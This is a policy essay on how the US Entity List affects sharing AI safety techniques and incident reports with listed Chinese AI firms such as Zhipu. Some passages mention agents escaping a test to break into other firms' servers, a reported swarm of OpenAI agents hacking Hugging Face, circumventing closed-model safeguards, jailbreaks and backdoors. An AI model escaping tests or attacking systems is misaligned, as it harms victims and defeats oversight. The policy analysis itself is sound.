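By early 2026, some Chinese experts were publicly asking for the talks to resume. AI Safety in China reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made this request at Davos in January. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a new AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work on best practices for keeping AI models away from "non-state actors", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

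On September 20, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterward that the dialogue was now in place and that the next meeting might follow in two months. He also said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he didn't explain how the system would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the countries had held their first dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

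Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, thinks the system could work without much trust, because both countries only have to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. They would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and procedures for emergencies. But a new channel is only useful if somebody answers, and in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

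Nothing announced so far gives listed firms a role in the system. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, pointed out that the proposal left out private companies. That seems a serious weakness, since the companies run the models and would usually be the first to know about an incident.

A warning could still reach Zhipu through the US and Chinese governments. If an American lab discovered that its agents had escaped a test and were breaking into other companies' servers, it could alert the US government. US officials could then alert Chinese officials, who could tell Chinese developers to check their systems. A short warning like this contains little or no technology, so the Entity List would be unlikely to block it.

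If Washington included the lab's unpublished analysis of how the agents escaped, passing it to Zhipu could require a license. A political agreement to share incident reports doesn't by itself change the EAR, so the two governments would have to decide what recipients may do with the reports. If they want developers to fix problems quickly, BIS could issue a standing permission as part of the arrangement.

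In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company's chief executive told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's requests for help with its defense, so the team used an open Chinese model. The model helped, and the company did not have to contact its developer because the weights were already public.

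### Joint research since 2019

MLex predicted that Zhipu's listing would hurt international cooperation. Testing that prediction would require data on the company's contacts before and after the listing. Most private contacts leave no public record, so published papers are much easier to count.

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in the Web of Science, a database of academic papers. She found that AI collaboration between Chinese and American researchers peaked in 2019 and joint papers have made up a declining share of publications in recent years. She sees two clusters forming, one around each country.

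BIS added Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek to the Entity List in 2019, so the date suggests a link, but the study did not test for one. It counted all joint papers without separating out researchers at listed organizations, and most Chinese researchers work elsewhere.

A falling share also doesn't have to mean fewer joint papers. If Chinese and American researchers write 1,000 papers together every year while the total grows from 10,000 to 20,000, the joint share falls from 10 to 5 percent. Chinese output has in fact grown fast. Authors based in China led 40 percent of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, twice the proportion in 2020.

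Scientists also give other reasons for the decline. The Wire China's interviewees mentioned visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. The pandemic cut travel from 2020. A professor at a large public university said everyone "tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side", and that he was very careful with Chinese colleagues even though all his research was public. Mengye Ren of New York University said people worried about whether to even give a talk at a Chinese university. Neither was talking only about listed institutions.

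The political strain in 2026 also had a source other than the Entity List. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract capabilities from American models. These three companies are not on the Entity List, so if an American lab stopped talking to Alibaba that month, a listing was not the reason.

A better study would compare listed companies with similar unlisted ones. In a made-up example, SenseTime's joint papers with American universities fall from 100 a year to 60 after its listing, while an unlisted competitor's fall from 100 to 80. General US-China tension would then explain a loss of about 20 papers, and the listing perhaps another 20.

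Even this comparison could overstate or understate the effect of a listing. BIS doesn't choose companies at random, and SenseTime's reported role in Xinjiang might have driven partners away without any listing, so the comparison could exaggerate the effect. But if listing some Chinese companies made American universities nervous about all of them, the competitor's papers would fall too, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect.

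Joint papers are also a poor measure of private exchanges, which the license requirement affects most. Research that the partners intend to publish generally needs no license, so a decline in joint papers would mostly reflect caution or politics. Publication databases don't show when an American lab decides not to send Zhipu a private report on a dangerous flaw, or when it applies to BIS for a license and gives up waiting.

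## The dispute over sharing safety techniques with listed companies

People who argue about AI safety cooperation with China rarely mention the Entity List. Most write about advanced chips or government talks, and only some of their reasons apply to the California researcher's test suite.

The case for keeping the license requirement depends on three premises: that techniques for making AI safer can also make it more capable or more useful, that listed firms would put some of that improvement to military use or surveillance, and that the United States can delay those firms by withholding unpublished techniques. If all three are true, the restriction may be worth some loss of contact on AI safety.

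### Techniques with more than one use

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is the best short statement of the dual-use objection. The American research organization published it two weeks after BIS listed Zhipu. The paper concerns China in general and describes three ways safety work can help a competitor.

Some safety techniques work equally well for other purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn better ratings. The raters can reward it for refusing to explain nerve agents or for repeating Communist Party ideology. Other techniques need some adaptation. For example, a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help a developer train it to do so. Safety research can also produce insights that later improve capabilities. According to RAND,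 interpretability research has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to developers who can't buy enough advanced chips.

The RLHF example shows that safety techniques can be dual-use, but it does little to illustrate the license requirement, because RLHF has been public for years and Zhipu can use it freely. The cyberattack test is a better example, since evaluators often keep such tests private.

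One objection is that China's skilled researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND partly accepts this but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. Evaluators put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 about four to seven months behind the leading closed models, so a technique that saved Zhipu one month would close a noticeable part of the gap. But if Zhipu takes three extra months to find a flaw in its own model, its users spend those months with an unsafe model.

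### The comparison with nuclear locks

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

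The United States did not share the locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan. According to RAND, US policymakers feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, which could increase overall risk. RAND sees a similar danger in sharing AI safety techniques, the "seatbelts and brakes," with Chinese organizations, because they might then develop or deploy AI faster. China's armed forces could start relying on systems that were slightly safer but still unreliable, and a failure might set off a crisis.

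Suppose a safety technique cuts the number of serious failures per use by 25 percent. If people use the system a third more often because of the improvement, the total number of failures stays the same. If they also start using it for more dangerous tasks, the technique increases the total harm.

The comparison therefore depends on whether unreliability is currently stopping anyone from releasing or using models. It doesn't seem to be stopping Zhipu, which published GLM-5.3's weights even though simple techniques could get around the model's safeguards most of the time, so better safeguards would probably not lead the company to release many more models. Unreliability seems more likely to stop a military commander from using a model. This is a good reason to withhold methods that make a model more dependable at any task, but a weak reason to withhold a filter for questions about nerve agents,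 because an army has little use for such a filter.

RAND also notes from this history that American and Soviet experts already knew each other, which helped the two countries cooperate. The lack of earlier contact hindered cooperation with Pakistan and China, even though circumstances tended to favor sharing. RAND therefore wants American experts to keep talking to Chinese ones, but thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation. It suggests topics such as risk management, "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. Most discussion of these topics needs no BIS license.

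### The human-rights objection

BIS listed SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek for enabling repression in Xinjiang, so the case against helping them doesn't depend on military uses. Some safety techniques could make surveillance work better. For example, fairness researchers study why a face recognition system makes more mistakes with one ethnic group, and the same methods could help the police in Xinjiang identify Uighurs.

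One reply is that SenseTime and iFlytek now build language models too, and the police gain nothing when a chatbot stops explaining how to make a poison. This is a convincing argument for sharing a report of one dangerous answer, but less convincing for sharing an unpublished method of training refusals, which a company could also use to make its model refuse questions about Xinjiang.

Some people would object even to a harmless exchange, because they think nobody should work with a company that has helped to repress a minority. Choosing a safer technique would not resolve their objection. Supporters of sharing would have to argue that a warning mainly protects the public, and that people who use a flawed model should not suffer for its developer's conduct. BIS has accepted a little of this reasoning, since it reviews exports of some protective and medical goods to these firms case by case.

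### Whether export controls are a form of safety work

The essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* claims that chip controls reduce risk by limiting how many people control powerful AI. It responds to Zilan Qian, who argued that when Americans call export controls "AI safety", Chinese researchers become less willing to cooperate on other safety problems. The essay accepts that controls hamper engagement somewhat, but holds that controls and engagement can coexist because different organizations handle them. The US government and RAND work on controls, while METR, a California organization that evaluates AI models, and Concordia AI talk to the Chinese side. The essay also supports controls because it counts human rights abuses and mass surveillance as safety problems.

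According to Domino Theory, Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy memo that if Chinese models caught up with American ones, developers in both countries would feel pressure to release products faster, and both governments might hesitate to regulate. Bessent said he didn't think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead. The consultant Paul Triolo replied that Anthropic had not explained how safety talks would survive tougher controls, and that describing Chinese progress as the product of loopholes and illicit copying would make those talks harder.

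Both arguments are weaker for the Entity List than for chip controls. Chip controls do not directly restrict METR's work, because METR doesn't sell chips. But METR, like an AI company, would need a license to send Zhipu an unpublished test suite, and Concordia AI would need one to forward it. The List therefore restricts the organizations that are supposed to handle engagement. A few hundred test prompts are also unlikely to affect the American lead much, although an unpublished training method might.

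### The case for sharing

The argument for loosening the restriction also depends on several premises:

1. Accidents and misuse involving Chinese models can harm people in other countries.
2. Listed firms make models that many people use, including outside China.
3. Some unpublished American information would help those firms make their models safer.
4. The gain in safety would outweigh whatever else the firms learned.

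The first two claims are hard to dispute, since anyone can download Zhipu's open models. The third is plausible because CAISI's private attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded where public ones had failed, but Zhipu would also have to act on what it learned.

Another objection to the third premise is that users can remove an open model's safeguards. Even so, a private demonstration of how easily the safeguards fail might persuade Zhipu to hold back the weights of a more dangerous model.

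Attackers can discover a flaw themselves even if researchers keep it secret. If the California researcher tells nobody, everyone who relies on the model's safeguards stays exposed. Opponents of sharing usually reply that Zhipu could use the same attack against American models. She could reduce that risk by warning the American developers first and giving them time to fix their models.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a rough test. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Sheehan, who studies China's AI sector at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the countries could share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. He admits that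 testing for a capability can be hard to separate from building it. Where technical exchange is too risky, he would limit the discussion to general approaches.

This test addresses the right question, but a licensing officer would have trouble using it because there is no agreed unit of safety and the result depends on the recipient. A technique that blocks 25 percent more jailbreaks and raises a coding score by 2 percent looks like a good trade for a chatbot company, but worse if the company's main customer is an army that wanted better code. The test also leaves out RAND's worry that people will use a safer system more.

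Sheehan doesn't think sharing requires trust. Each country would act for its own reasons, an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but a detailed conversation often reveals whether those officials have thought about it. He also expects that some future safety breakthroughs may come from China. That would be an argument for a two-way exchange with listed firms, since American labs can already receive Zhipu's findings but often can't send a detailed answer.

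*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) proposes regular meetings between government experts from both countries. The meetings would start with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would compare testing protocols, red-teaming methods, and ways to align models with their users' intentions and keep them inside safe environments.

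This goes well beyond the nontechnical topics that RAND prefers. Limiting the meetings to officials would not fully meet RAND's objection, because Chinese officials could pass what they learned to companies or the army. The meetings could also fail if the two countries send people with different expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that in Geneva in 2024 the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade.

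### Trading looser controls for a safety pact

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, would go further. He told The Wire China in May 2026 that the United States should consider loosening its chip controls, but only if China agreed to a safety pact in return. He mainly fears that criminals and terrorists will get powerful AI from open Chinese models. Only China can stop its labs from releasing such models, and he thinks the chip controls have kept those labs only about six months behind.

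Under Mallaby's pact, each government would review models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and the most powerful models would not be open. He compares it to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union supported despite their rivalry.

Mallaby mentions two friends who disagree with him. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School thinks the nuclear comparison is weak because civilian and military uses of AI are harder to tell apart, so a treaty could not easily define what it bans. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says China can't be trusted, to which Mallaby replies that Khrushchev wasn't reliable either. McGuire also says the chip controls will matter more as AI needs more computing power.

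Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2023. He changed his mind partly because people raised AI safety with him, unprompted, on an eight-day book tour of China. He had about 30 conversations there and doesn't claim they are representative. His translator warned him that few people in the Communist Party wanted to do anything but accelerate AI development.

Several supporters of engagement reject this kind of bargain. Sheehan argues that a country will not make real progress on safety if it treats the work as a concession, and that the United States should walk away if that is all China wants. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the talks, as does McGuire, who favors tighter controls.

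The governments could in theory trade a company's removal from the Entity List in the same way. That would be a crude means of helping safety researchers, because removing Zhipu would lift the license requirement for most other EAR99 items as well as safety tests.

### Which areas of research are easiest to share

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers that includes Yoshua Bengio, assessed which technical safety topics rivals could cooperate on with the least risk. They chose four areas where cooperation was emerging or had prominent supporters. Relying on judgment rather than an experiment, they considered four risks in each area: cooperation might advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help one rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

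Bucknall and colleagues judged that cooperation would be easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not advise against cooperating on the latter two. The table summarizes their reasoning and also shows how the license requirement would probably apply to unpublished American material sent to Zhipu.

| Area | Main concern | Safer forms | License for Zhipu? |
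|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a model or data center | Inspectors could see sensitive hardware, and a partner could hide a backdoor | Checking only agreed facts; developing the tools in the open | Probably, for unpublished tools |
| Protocols: shared procedures and definitions | Countries could use the process to promote their own interests | Writing down what both sides already know | Usually not |
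| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | Partners could use it to build more capable models | General software for running tests | Yes, for unpublished software |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Ways of getting the best performance out of a model can also improve it | Tests for false or biased answers; research on making tests reliable | Probably |

Evaluation is one area where safety is hard to separate from capability. Evaluators found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers now build the instruction into some products. A developer can also try to raise a model's score on a test of a dangerous skill. Yet Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in jointly building some benchmarks, and they point to early work on testing models without revealing the test data.

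The license requirement partly matches this ranking, since it restricts evaluations, where the risks are greater, and leaves most work on protocols unrestricted. But it treats a test for biased answers the same as a method for bringing out a model's full hacking ability. If both are unpublished and American, a researcher probably needs a license to send Zhipu either one.

The study does not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area, so an area where cooperation is easy could also be one where it is fairly useless. It also does not claim that its list of risks is complete. A private report about a flaw in Zhipu's own model doesn't fit neatly into any of the four areas, although it may be among the easiest things to separate from capability. Such a report could consist of a prompt, a description of the bad answer and a request to fix it.

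### Where American and Chinese concerns overlap

The other side may have no interest in a technique that is safe to share. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, for shared concerns. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and marked 430 passages by type of risk or policy. They then rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

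They found strong overlap on making AI systems reliable and telling users how those systems work. They also found support in both countries' documents for using AI to improve safety and for consulting a range of experts and companies. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, interpretability, model evaluations and adversarial testing, and weak on privacy, legal liability and the disclosure of information.

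Some of the evidence comes from listed firms. SenseTime wrote of an "interpretability risk" that arises from people's limited understanding of algorithms. Zhipu argued in its paper on GLM-130B that giving more people access to language models was a better defense against harm than restricting them. An American evaluator who hopes to persuade Zhipu to hold back a model should probably know about this argument.

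China and the United States also both worried about AI and chemical weapons but understood the problem differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for content about hazardous chemicals, which it treated as illegal content in the same category as gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the question was how much more an AI system would help someone build a weapon than the internet already does. If neither side noticed this difference, they could misinterpret each other's test results.

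Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss dangerous capabilities, while standards bodies handle reliability and adversarial testing for commercial products. They also suggest that an existing industry group on labeling AI-generated content consider involving Chinese companies. A listed firm could take part in much of this without anyone needing a license, particularly now that standards work is exempt.

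The researchers collected their documents in April 2024, and the American side of the comparison relies heavily on a Biden executive order that the Trump administration has since rescinded. They settled disagreements through discussion and did not formally measure how consistently they had marked the passages. The study is a reasonable guide to topics for a first meeting, but it doesn't show what either government wants now or which techniques are safe to share. Reliability, for example, has some of the strongest overlap, but RAND fears it would make Chinese military systems more usable.

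### What BIS could change

The remedies in this table could help with different parts of the problem. Some have proponents, while others are only possibilities inferred from how BIS has treated other exports.

| Remedy | What it would permit | Main risk | Proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS guidance on safety exchange | Contact that is already legal but that cautious institutions avoid | Senders might read it too broadly | Bloomfield and colleagues, for biosecurity tests only |
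| Narrow license exception | Approved organizations could send certain safety material without individual licenses | A listed firm could reuse the material before BIS noticed | Bloomfield and colleagues, for biosecurity tests; only a logical possibility for listed firms |
| General license for incident and vulnerability reports | Private warnings with enough detail to reproduce a flaw | A listed firm could use the flaw against other models | Only a logical possibility for AI, with a precedent for Huawei |
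| Case-by-case review in individual entries | Nothing automatically, but applicants would not face a presumption of denial | Long waits and inconsistent decisions | Only a logical possibility for AI safety, with a precedent in the 2019 entries |
| Government-run channels | Officials and their experts could compare tests and safeguards | Useful details might never reach the companies, or might reach the army | MacCarthy and Schonander; Sheehan |
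| No change | Published work, opinions and standards work | Details of dangerous flaws might not reach the developer | None specifically, though RAND's preference for nontechnical topics fits it |

Guidance would be the easiest option to defend, because it would not let listed firms receive anything they cannot legally receive now. Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS to confirm that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve US national security, and that conducting them does not count as helping to develop biological weapons. BIS could also explain when a report about a listed firm's own model counts as technology under the export rules. This explanation would help a university worried about breaking the rules more than a researcher whose material clearly needs a license.

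A general license for flaw reports would address the nerve agent example more directly. BIS could limit it to flaws in models that the recipient has already released, and allow senders to share the prompts but not the program that generated them. It could also require the sender to warn any affected American developers first and give BIS a copy. These limits would answer much of RAND's objection, since Zhipu would learn about one failure and not how to build a better model. They would be less likely to satisfy someone who objects to any cooperation with a company involved in Xinjiang.

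A license exception could cover whole test suites, so it would be more useful to Zhipu but also riskier. BIS would have to write one specifically for listed firms, because the biosecurity exception that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would probably exclude them.

Case-by-case review would let the departments treat a bias test for iFlytek differently from a hacking test for BAAI. But it would not speed up their decisions, and exporters focused on China already report typical waits of about seven months.

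Government channels suit short warnings that don't need much technical detail. For anything longer, the two governments would first have to settle whether a Chinese ministry could pass unpublished American material on to a listed firm.

American companies might also decline to share what BIS allowed. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, and the company's program for defending software against such models included no Chinese institutions when it began. A new permission would probably matter most to independent evaluators and university researchers, who have fewer commercial secrets to protect.

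Even if BIS doesn't change the rules, the restriction could grow as BIS lists more companies. Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, warned that policymakers close to Trump might expand the List dramatically. The trade talks have since delayed new listings. If BIS published the decision on DeepSeek, American researchers could also need a license to send that company unpublished safety tests.
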